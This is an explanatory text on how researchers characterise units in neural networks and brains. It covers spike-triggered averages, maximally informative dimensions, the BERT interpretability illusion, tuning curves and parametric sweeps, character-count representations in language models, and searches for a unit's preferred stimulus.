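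Now suppose the two inputs are independent, but each follows an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero. Most values are slightly below the mean and a few are far above it, much as a photograph can have large dim areas and a few bright spots. For this neuron, the second weight in the STA is −0.18 times the first, when it should be −0.5 times. More data doesn't correct this error, and whitening doesn't either, because the inputs are already uncorrelated.

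Lesica and colleagues compare this to stimulating one eye more often than the other, then counting spikes to test which eye drives a neuron. Their remedy is to give more weight to stimuli that are rare among those of the same length. This works well with two inputs, but it requires estimating how probable each stimulus is, which becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows.

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, measured how large the error can be with real photographs. They simulated a simple cell viewing patches of 30 × 30 pixels and computed the STA from the exact firing probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. After whitening, the STA's overlap with the true filter was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is perpendicular. Felsen and colleagues estimated the features of their cat simple cells with an STA corrected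 for correlations, so their estimates could have the same kind of bias. They also repeated their test on ten more complex cells, using features taken from responses to gratings, and the difference between natural and random stimuli remained.

### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues proposed a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the stimulus distribution. It starts with a guess v at the filter and computes u = v·x for every stimulus. It then makes one histogram of u for all the stimuli and another for only those that drew a spike. If v has nothing to do with the response, directly or through correlations, the two histograms have the same shape. The method measures how much they differ as

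$$I(v) = \int p_v(u \mid \text{spike})\,\log_2 \frac{p_v(u \mid \text{spike})}{p_v(u)}\,du$$

This is the information, in bits, that u carries about a spike. The algorithm adjusts v to maximize this information, occasionally accepting a decrease to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

The method avoids the STA's bias because it compares the stimuli that drew spikes with the stimuli the experimenter showed. If the response depends on x only through k·x, no other direction can carry more information about spikes than k, even if the stimulus set is lopsided. In the simulated simple cell, the overlap with the true filter rose to 0.92 with about 50,000 spikes.

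A unit may also have more than one filter. To check, the experimenter repeats some stimuli, estimates the total information per spike from how the firing rate varies, and compares it with the best I(v). For a simulated complex cell, one direction captured about 60% of the total, but even a random direction often does as well because the correlations in photographs are so strong. Two directions together captured about 90%, which matched the cell's two true filters to within the noise.

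The method still assumes that only a few directions matter, and its error grows in proportion to the number of stimulus dimensions divided by the number of spikes. It also doesn't answer Rust and Movshon's objection that fitted models leave out mechanisms such as adaptation.

Sharpee and colleagues also simulated an auditory neuron and played it two recordings, one of English prose and one of Russian. The two spike-triggered averages (STAs) differed from each other and from the true filter, while the most informative directions agreed almost perfectly. An experimenter who had only the STAs might have concluded that the neuron's filter depended on the language.

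### The BERT illusion

Reading top-activating examples from a corpus is also a natural-stimulus experiment, usually without controls. Topic, vocabulary, punctuation and style all vary together in text. The researcher looks at the strongest responses and often doesn't check how common their shared property is in the rest of the corpus, the comparison that p_v(u) provides above. Rust and Movshon accept natural stimuli for exploring neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, and most latents fit that description. By their standard, a corpus search is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis about a latent, but that hypothesis then needs a separate test.

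Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different meanings in different datasets. BERT is a language model from 2018 that can turn a sentence into a vector, here with 768 entries. They treated each entry of the final layer as a neuron and ranked 624,712 sentences from four datasets by activation. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

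To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%), so the patterns were mostly real properties of the top sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Annotators also found patterns for random directions in the 768-dimensional space about as often as for neurons, in 27 of 33 cases (82%). A recognizable pattern is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a particular direction to represent anything.

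Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. Sentences that are close together in that space also tend to be similar, so the ten farthest along a direction often share a pattern even if the direction doesn't represent it. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. Their measure of this effect was higher for directions with patterns (0.026) than for those without (0.010), but the scale goes up to 1. Annotators also varied widely, reporting from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

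The same study found that some directions in BERT keep a consistent meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Among 915 common tokens, such a trend appeared in 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any one dataset, but in only 1.9% in all four. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce about one such pair in 13 million. A list of top sentences from one dataset doesn't show which directions these are.

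SAE latents may be less prone to this illusion, because training makes each one zero on most inputs, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence. But their labels still depend on the corpus. Most of the labeling studies that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate drew their examples from a single dataset, such as general web text, The Pile (a large mixed collection) or physics papers. If two such studies label similar latents differently, their different corpora could be the reason.

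### Labels for random networks

A label can also be accurate but give little information about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights, either including or excluding the embeddings, with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that the input carried no consistent information about the text.

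For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each one from the text that activated it. Llama then used the label to judge whether the latent had really been active on highlighted tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar too.

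Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range. A latent that is active only on the word "however" is easy to label correctly, but it can exist in a network that has learned nothing.

A random network can produce latents like these because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features that are mostly zero and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

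$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before, so an SAE can still find z. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random layers with ReLUs may even make the data look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the result in language models.

Other comparisons have been more favorable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks in the smallest Pythia models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on chess models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They conclude only that a high average label score can't show that an SAE has found what training adds, so researchers should also report the score for a random network.

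### Separating two properties that occur together

In a corpus where every French passage is about cooking and every English passage is about something else, a latent's top ten examples are all French recipes. The latent might respond to French, to cooking, or only to the two together.

More text from the same corpus cannot settle the question. Let L be 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, let T be 1 for cooking and 0 otherwise, and suppose the response is

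$$r = w_L L + w_T T$$

Since L and T are equal in every passage, the response is always (w_L + w_T)L. The data determine the sum of the weights but not how it divides between language and topic. Maximizing information doesn't help either, because L and T carry exactly the same information about the response. The experimenter has to write the two kinds of passage that the corpus lacks, shown in the last two rows here:

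| Input | If the latent responds to French | If it responds to cooking | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | active | active | active |
| English text on law | silent | silent | silent |
| English recipe | silent | active | silent |
| French text on law | active | silent | silent |

Suppose the average activations, from top to bottom, are 6.0, 0, 0.2 and 5.6. Changing English to French raises the activation by 5.8 for recipes and 5.6 for law, an average of 5.7. Changing law to recipes raises it by 0.4 in French and 0.2 in English, an average of 0.3. The latent therefore responds to French, and "French recipes" would have been the wrong label.

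In a real corpus, two properties such as language and topic rarely overlap completely, but a latent's top examples can still include none of the exceptions. If 99% of the French passages are about cooking and the latent responds equally to all French text, there is about a 90% chance that its top ten examples are all about cooking. A larger corpus with the same proportions would give the same odds. The researcher can instead measure the latent's activation on the 1% of French passages about other subjects, which tests the label without artificial text.

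Inputs written by the experimenter also have confounds. A recipe contains quantities, short commands and a numbered list, all of which remain when it is translated into English. If the latent had been active on the English recipe, the experimenter would still have needed to test it on a text with the same layout but no food, such as a chemistry protocol, before labeling it "cooking".

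## Tuning curves and parametric sweeps

The French recipe test gave each property only two values. Other properties, such as the angle of a bar or the length of a line of text, can take many values, and an experimenter can step through them in order while keeping the rest of the stimulus fixed. This is a parametric sweep. It produces a tuning curve, which plots the unit's mean response against one stimulus variable. If v is the variable and x(v) is the stimulus made for each of its values, the tuning curve is

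$$T(v) = f(x(v))$$

where f is the unit's response function.

The classic example comes from Hubel and Wiesel, who showed bars to cats and found that many V1 cells respond to a bar at one orientation and hardly at all to the same bar turned by 90 degrees. To plot this, an experimenter fixes the bar's position, length, width and brightness and rotates it in steps. The curve usually has a single hump, which researchers often describe with a Gaussian:

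$$T(\theta) = b + A\,e^{-(\theta-\theta_0)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here b is the baseline rate, A is the height of the peak above baseline, θ₀ is the preferred orientation and σ sets the width. A cell with b = 2 spikes per second, A = 20 spikes per second, θ₀ = 60 degrees and σ = 20 degrees fires 22 spikes per second at 60 degrees, about 14 at 80 degrees and barely above baseline at 120 degrees. A bar looks the same after a half-turn, so twelve orientations in steps of 15 degrees cover the full range. Showing each orientation 25 times for 200 milliseconds takes one minute in total.

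Unlike a list of top-activating examples, a tuning curve shows where a unit's response falls off. Measuring one also requires no special noise distribution, because the experimenter isn't trying to recover a filter. But the experimenter has to choose the variable in advance, and a unit that responds to something else may give a flat or misleading curve.

### Curved shapes in V4 and AlexNet

Many V4 neurons prefer curves and corners, which orientation alone describes poorly. Pasupathy and Connor therefore used simple closed shapes and described each point on the outline by its angular position around the shape's center and its curvature, from concave to sharply convex. They used 51 shapes at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images.

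Changing a shape alters several parts of its outline at once, so they needed a model to work out which part mattered. The model gives every point on the outline a score

$$g(a,c) = e^{-(a-\mu_a)^2/2\sigma_a^2}\;e^{-(c-\mu_c)^2/2\sigma_c^2}$$

where a is the point's angular position and c its curvature. The best-scoring point sets the predicted response to the shape. In effect, the model multiplies two tuning curves, one for position and one for curvature. One V4 neuron, for example, responded best to shapes with a sharp point on the left.

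Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same 362 shapes to AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained to classify photographs. They coined the term "artiphysiology" for studying artificial units the way physiologists study recorded neurons. They analyzed 22,096 distinct units, because most of AlexNet's more than 1.5 million units are copies that respond to different places in the image.

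Many of these units fitted the model about as well as good V4 neurons did. For one unit in the second convolutional layer, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.78. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes brought 99% of the correlations below 0.07, so the model could not fit arbitrary responses. Training also mattered, since only about 14% of units in a network with random weights had correlations above 0.5.

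Two further tests showed how much a good fit can miss. The first was to move the shapes, because V4 neurons largely keep their shape preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its responses had almost no correlation with those at the center, so it was responding to different shapes. Only units in the deepest four layers typically kept their preferences as V4 neurons do.

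In the second test, which used photographs, the same unit responded most strongly to images containing lines at one orientation, both in textures and at the edges of objects. The shapes it preferred had long edges running at that angle to a sharp point at the upper left, so an experimenter who had only the shapes would have mislabeled it as a detector of such points.

In deeper layers, the shapes also drove the units weakly. For the ten best-fitting units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers two to four, and more than eight times the response in the last layer. The unit for the category "red wolf" preferred shapes with ear-like points at the top, which makes sense, but shape was evidently a small part of what drove it. Pospisil and colleagues take the result as support for artificial stimuli, because simple shapes revealed something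 about units that respond to whole categories of object. That seems fair, provided the shape preference isn't taken as a full description of the unit.

### Curve detectors in neurons and latents

An experimenter who draws the stimuli can also vary two properties independently. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, another image network, by drawing artificial curves over a range of orientations and radii and recording every neuron's response to each. Gorton (2024) writes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that these detectors are probably the network's best characterized neurons.

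Each neuron's response peaked around one orientation, and as the orientation changed, one neuron's response fell while another's rose. The neurons were much less selective for radius. The most effective drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average response to photographs. To check that the neurons were responding to curvature, the team also drew angles made of two straight lines and rounded them off in steps. The peak response grew as the angle became more like an arc.

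But no neuron in the family was tuned to curves at certain orientations. Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers and ran the same sweep on the latents. Some latents closely matched known curve detector neurons, and others peaked at the missing orientations. The network had apparently represented those curves across several neurons, so a sweep of one neuron at a time would not find them.

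The latents also helped explain a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE mostly split it into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the latent that responded to both fell, while the maximum activations of the other two rose. This suggests that the combined latent resulted partly from a flaw in the SAE. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without counting how common they are. The comparison of neurons and latents is still unusually direct because Gorton tested both on exactly the same drawings.

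### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed sweep of a language model so far. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. Its input tokens don't include their character counts. To predict a line break correctly, the model has to determine how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits.

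For stimuli, they took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and put new ones in at the last word boundary before a chosen width. They did this for 28 widths, from 15 characters to 150 in steps of five. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width. They then computed a tuning curve for each latent:

$$T_i(c) = \text{mean of } z_i \text{ over all tokens with character count } c$$

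where z_i is the latent's activation and c is the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token. The latents came from a dictionary of ten million, trained with a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

Ten latents had smooth curves that varied strongly with the character count. Each was active over a limited range of counts, and neighboring ranges overlapped, so two latents were active for most counts. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place, and note that animals' sense of number also becomes coarser for larger numbers.

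Hubel and Wiesel held everything but the bar fixed, whereas these curves average over varying words. Averaging isolates the effect of the character count only if nothing else changes with the count. Rewrapping the text largely solves this problem for the words, since the same word lands at many counts. Line width still changes with the count, because a count of 100 can occur only in lines at least 100 characters wide, which leaves 11 of the 28 widths. Gurnee and colleagues also found three latents that were all active from about 20 to 45 characters. One responded at every width, one responded more strongly in wide lines, and one responded more strongly near the end of the line. Separating them requires a curve for each width.

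The researchers used the same data to study how the model stores the count. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's activations at an early layer, then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these 150 averages vary most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. In the space they span, the averages formed a long, twisting curve, with the ten latents spaced along it.

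The curve would have been easy to miss. A linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of activations, explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, and this could have been read as evidence that the model keeps the count along a single straight direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would use the space poorly, since 150 distinguishable values would need either tiny gaps between neighbors or very large activations. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbors apart without such large activations.

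#### Testing whether the model uses the count

A tuning curve shows that a latent's activation goes along with the count. To find out whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues edited it. Their test prompt had lines about 50 characters wide, and the last line had reached 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", didn't fit, so the model predicted a line break. They then replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

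$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where a is the activation at the last token and μ is the average for a given count. They made this change in three adjacent early layers, with a matching change at the token before. Editing only the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. In a separate test on the larger dataset, removing those directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The patching result comes from one prompt, but together the two tests make a good case that the model uses this representation.

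#### The wrong variables

Gurnee and colleagues admit that they first looked for the wrong variables. They began with probes and patching but made little progress because the probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They hadn't realized that they needed to treat character count and line width separately, and they didn't expect the model to store line width only at the line-break tokens. They eventually used the latents to find the right variables.

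Reading examples of the latents had not been enough either, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks and their differences became clear only on the rewrapped text. The dictionary supplied the candidates and the sweep distinguished them, so neither would have worked well alone.

### Replications in open models

In 2026, several groups looked for the same representation in open-weight models. The broadest comparison is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the layer where a linear probe best predicted the character count, how well it did so, and how much of the variance of the average activations lay in three directions.

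| Model | Best layer | Variance in count explained by probe | Variance of averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 85% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 49% | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 72% | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 78.8% |

The main result held up. In Llama and Gemma 2, SAE latents had hill-shaped tuning curves whose peaks covered almost the whole line. The best layer in the open models was never among the first two, and three directions were usually enough to describe the count, whereas in Haiku the count was already clear after the first layer and took six directions to describe. GPT-2 was the exception, with messier curves and poor performance on the task. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M, so size alone doesn't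 explain the difference. T-Tech also found that automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position.

This replication used only one line width, a weakness the original avoided, so the number of characters remaining is always about 150 minus the number already written. A latent that measures distance to the end of the line would therefore have just as neat a tuning curve as one that counts from the start. T-Tech also reports that, in the stronger models, the average activations trace a spiral that repeats about every 155 characters. That is close to the length of the sweep, so only a sweep over other widths could show whether the period comes from the model or the stimuli.

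Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, independently examined Llama 3.1 8B and got similar figures. The fifth layer was again the best, and three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance. Removing those directions sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random ones had little effect. To improve the model, they then trained it to make its spiral more regular, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

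Surprisingly, copying only the tidier spiral from the retrained model into the original barely reduced the error, which was still 12.9. Retraining must also have changed something else that performance depends on. Three directions chosen from a sweep can therefore affect the model's behavior and still leave out much of what determines how well it does the task. This is consistent with the patching experiment in Haiku, which substituted a different count instead of a sharper version of the same one.

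Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a related mechanism in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to write sentences of a given number of words, and varied the number. Three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together tracked how close the sentence was to its target length. One was strongest early in the sentence, one in the middle and one right at the end. The same heads also tracked the lengths of random character strings, where the model had to infer the target from earlier strings. The model's representations of length and position had the same curved geometry as in Haiku. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so this replication is less independent than the others.

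In Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small transformer learned from scratch to break lines. Removing the directions that would later hold the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. This supports the view that the curve is useful to the model and isn't just a by-product of how text is laid out.

### Sweeping two variables at once

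A tuning curve extends naturally to a grid when a response may depend on two quantities. Anthropic's 2025 work on circuits used such grids for addition, with one of the two numbers being added along each axis and the feature's activation shown at each point. For whole numbers from 0 to 99, a full grid needs 10,000 short prompts.

The pattern on the grid indicates what the feature responds to. If only the first number matters, the active points form a stripe parallel to one axis. A feature for a particular sum produces a diagonal line, because 36 + 9 and 30 + 15 give the same total. If only the last digits matter, the pattern repeats every ten steps in both directions. A single tuning curve isn't always enough to distinguish these cases. With the second number fixed at 9, a feature for "the first number is 36" and a feature for "the sum is 45" have the same curve.

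Gurnee and colleagues used a similar grid to study the final step of line breaking, with the number of characters left on the line on one axis and the length of the next word on the other. One kind of latent was active only when the next word was too long to fit. Another was active when the word would barely fit, and made a line break less likely. Sweeping word length while keeping plenty of room on the line would have given a flat curve for both.

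A grid also shows where a model fails. Todd and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 1,074 questions of the form "What month is four months after June?", covering all twelve starting months and offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right when the starting month's number plus the offset came to 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was 36.3%.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds the numbers in this task much as it does in ordinary arithmetic, with internal patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, although anyone designing a sweep would probably expect units to repeat every 12 months. When Todd and colleagues later trained the model to do better on the task, the base-ten patterns became clearer and the others hardly changed. A sweep that stopped at a sum of 12 would have made it hard to tell a period of 10 from a period of 12.

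### One slice of a larger landscape

A tuning curve follows a single path through the space of possible stimuli. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) propose that all classic tuning curves are slices of a higher-dimensional "tuning landscape" whose height is the response. They started from images that strongly activated visual neurons in monkeys, changed the images gradually, and measured the responses. The responses fell off smoothly in a bell shape, and neurons in higher areas seemed sensitive to more dimensions.

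A simple model shows what a slice can miss. Suppose a unit responds according to the distance between the stimulus x and its preferred stimulus p:

$$f(x) = e^{-|x-p|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Now sweep x along a straight line that passes p at a distance d. The tuning curve is

$$T(v) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\;e^{-(v-v_0)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where v₀ is the point on the line closest to p. The curve has the same tidy bell shape wherever the line runs, and only its height reveals how far away the preferred stimulus is. If the line misses p by 2σ, the highest response in the sweep is 13.5% of the unit's true maximum. At 3σ it is 1.1%, which an experimenter with a noisy neuron might take for no response at all. The peak of a tuning curve is therefore the best stimulus on that line and may be far from the best stimulus overall.

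The range of the sweep also affects the shape of the tuning curve. A sweep that ends before v₀ produces a ramp, and the experimenter may conclude that the unit prefers more of the variable. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from macaque neurons and let each neuron's responses guide a search through images from two generators, one for textures and one for realistic objects. Tuning looked bell-shaped or ramp-like depending on how close the search had come to the features the neuron preferred.

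Even locating a receptive field with a sweep depends on choosing a suitable stimulus. Neurophysiologists often map receptive fields by moving a bar or a spot of light across a screen. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked this method on artificial networks, where the experimenter can compute the true receptive field. Mapping with bars was unreliable beyond the early to middle layers, because bars drive deeper units less effectively than photographs do. Fu warns that the same method may have misled physiologists about neurons in higher visual areas, where the true receptive fields are unknown.

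Sweeping more variables together would help, but the number of stimuli grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. The orientation curve described earlier took one minute. Adding five values each of length, width, contrast and speed, in every combination, would take 625 minutes, or more than ten hours of recording from one cell. Even for an artificial unit, ten variables with ten values each would need ten billion stimuli.

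The experimenter therefore has to leave most variables out, and one of those may matter. In Haiku, the rewrapped prose did not reveal that the string @@ would interfere with counting. Gurnee and colleagues found this by looking at what else the counting heads did. In listings of code changes, @@ marks a place where a new count may need to start, and some of the heads attend to it. Inserting @@ into the aluminum prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, although the line's length was unchanged. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

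### Which text variables can be swept

Character count within a line is close to ideal for a sweep, and few other properties of text are as convenient. A program can change it by moving line breaks without changing the words, and the correct value at every token is known exactly.

The next best case is a template with one slot. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled slots with years, days of the week, temperatures, ages and colors, and recorded SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. Many latents had smooth tuning curves over a limited range, much like the character-count latents. Several covered overlapping parts of the same variable, which is relevant to whether a single latent is the right unit to study.

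Most of the SAEs unexpectedly had latents for the last digit of the year, which were active once every ten years, as well as latents for the decade. Sampling only 1900, 1910, 1920 and so on would have made a last-digit latent's tuning curve look flat, and sweeping a single decade would have shown only one peak. A sweep needs steps fine enough and a range wide enough to reveal patterns the experimenter didn't expect.

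Tokenization can also complicate a sweep. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes, so going from 999 to 1000 adds a token as well as changing the value. Month names can also differ in token count. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) represents a word that the model splits, such as "Sept" and "ember", by the average of its pieces. That study compared number words, calendar terms and size adjectives in a large language model, and found the clearest order among the adjectives, from the diminutives up to "enormous" and "gigantic". Size adjectives have an order but no natural spacing, so the experimenter can test whether a curve rises or falls but can't learn much from its exact shape.

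Other variables are easy to measure but hard to change on their own. Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested four in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*: bracket nesting depth, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number. They also plotted tuning curves of SAE latents for Gemma 2 models. Bracket depth gave some of the neatest curves, including a latent that was active only outside all brackets and another that peaked at the greatest depth. The curves for number size were erratic. In the smaller Gemma model, 12 of the 20 latents that varied most with size were selective for particular values, but none rose or fell steadily.

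The difference may partly reflect the stimuli. Half of the bracket sequences were artificial, while the numbers came from web text and were sorted by digit count. A four-digit number on the web is often a year, and a seven-digit one may be a population or a price, so context changes with size. Putting different numbers into the same sentence would be a fairer test.

The bracket result is also weaker than its curves suggest. Bassi and Tomar report that in one Gemma layer the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while depth 0 is distinct, as one would expect if the model mainly represents whether a token is inside brackets. A probe for depth was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data. Their patching test replaced part of the activation at one depth with that from another and measured how much worse the probe performed, but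 not whether the model's output changed.

Qualities such as formality, sarcasm or politeness are harder still to sweep. Making a letter more formal changes its vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation together, and there is no scale for judging which letter is halfway between casual and formal. An experimenter can write five versions and plot the responses in order, but the horizontal axis combines all of these changes. One partial check is to make the letter more formal in two separate ways, first by changing only the greeting and sign-off and then by changing only the verbs. If the latent responds to just one of the two, "formality" is too broad a label.

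## The preferred stimulus and the search for it

A sweep finds the best stimulus along a path that the experimenter chose in advance. An experimenter with no good guess about the path can let the unit's responses guide the choice of stimuli and look for the one that drives it most. DiMattina and Zhang write this preferred stimulus as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

where f is the unit's response function and X is the set of allowed stimuli. X might contain every image a monitor can display, every image with a given contrast, or every image that a particular program can generate. The same unit can have a different preferred stimulus for each.

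### Peaks, ridges and saddles

It is natural to picture the preferred stimulus as the top of a hill, with weaker responses in every direction, but response functions can have other shapes. Take three units that depend on two stimulus variables:

$$f_{\text{peak}} = e^{-x_1^2-x_2^2} \qquad f_{\text{ridge}} = e^{-x_1^2} \qquad f_{\text{saddle}} = e^{-x_1^2+x_2^2}$$

With x₂ fixed at zero, a sweep of x₁ gives the same bell-shaped tuning curve for all three units, centered on x₁ = 0. The first unit's preferred stimulus is in fact (0, 0). The second responds equally well at any value of x₂, so every point on the line x₁ = 0 is a preferred stimulus. The third responds least when x₂ is zero, and moving to x₂ = 1 multiplies its response by 2.7.

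Complex cells in V1 have ridges. If the two filters in the standard model of such a cell, k₁ and k₂, are perpendicular and equally strong, then among stimuli of fixed contrast, every mixture of the form

$$x = k_1\cos\varphi + k_2\sin\varphi$$

produces the same, maximal response. Changing φ slides the stripes sideways. A search returns one of these stimuli, and the starting point may determine which.

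### How the limits on the stimulus affect the answer

The third unit above responds more strongly the further x₂ is from zero, so its preferred stimulus lies on the boundary of the allowed set. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem that extends this to a large class of networks. According to the theorem, the preferred stimulus of a neuron at the end of a series of layers lies on the boundary if each layer has no more neurons than the one before, each neuron's output always rises with its input, and the weight matrices are non-degenerate (no row is a linear combination of the others).

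The proof uses the chain rule. The gradient of the response with respect to the stimulus is

$$\nabla f = W_1^{T} D_1\, W_2^{T} D_2 \cdots W_L^{T} D_L$$

where W_l holds the weights into layer l and D_l is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of that layer's neurons. The last layer is a single neuron, so D_L is one positive number. Working from right to left, each later D has only positive entries on its diagonal, so it can't turn a nonzero vector into zero. The transposed weight matrices can't either, because of the first and third conditions. The gradient is therefore never zero, and from any point inside the allowed set, a small step uphill is possible.

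If the experimenter limits only the total contrast, the preferred stimulus will have the highest contrast allowed. This matches recordings from many neurons in vision, hearing and touch, which keep firing faster as contrast rises. Experimenters therefore often fix the contrast and search for the best pattern, but that pattern also depends on how the contrast is limited. Suppose a unit's response is g(k·x), with g increasing and k = (0.9, 0.1). If the total power x₁² + x₂² can be at most 1, the preferred stimulus is about (0.99, 0.11), which has the same proportions as the filter k. If each pixel can instead range from −1 to 1, the preferred stimulus is (1, 1). An experimenter who saw only the second result might think that both pixels matter equally, although the unit is nine times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

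The theorem covers only stimuli described by the activity of the input units, such as pixel brightness, so it doesn't rule out a peak in the middle of a sweep over orientation. Peaks are also possible in networks whose layers expand. For example, two neurons with an S-shaped activation function σ can take the same pixel x as input and feed an output of σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), which is highest at x = 0, a medium gray. The feed-forward layers of a transformer usually have several times as many neurons as inputs, so the theorem gives no guarantee for language models. With ReLUs, which are flat below their threshold, even a network that never expands can have a plateau of equally good stimuli inside the set.

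### Searching with responses alone

Harth and Tzanakou described one of the first automatic searches, ALOPEX (Algorithm of Pattern Extraction), in 1974. DiMattina and Zhang report that early experiments applied it to neurons in the visual midbrain of the frog. The experimenter shows an image, changes every pixel slightly at random, shows the new image and compares the two responses. If the response rose, each pixel tends to move further in the direction it just moved. If it fell, each pixel tends to move back. In a simple version, the update for pixel i is

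$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \gamma\,\Delta x_i\,\Delta r + \varepsilon_i$$

where Δx_i is the pixel's last change, Δr is the change in response, γ sets the step size and ε_i is fresh noise. A single step is close to random, because all the other pixels changed too. On average, however, the steps lead uphill. For small, independent changes with variance s²,

$$E[\Delta x_i\,\Delta r] \approx s^2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

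The averaging is slow. For a 30 × 30 pixel image, estimating the gradient's direction to within roughly 45 degrees takes about 900 random changes, even if the neuron's responses have no noise.

Later experiments used related methods in the visual and auditory cortex and found orientation preferences and suppressive sound frequencies that were already known, which suggests that the searches worked. But a local search can get stuck at a local maximum, and it samples too few stimuli to describe the rest of the response function.

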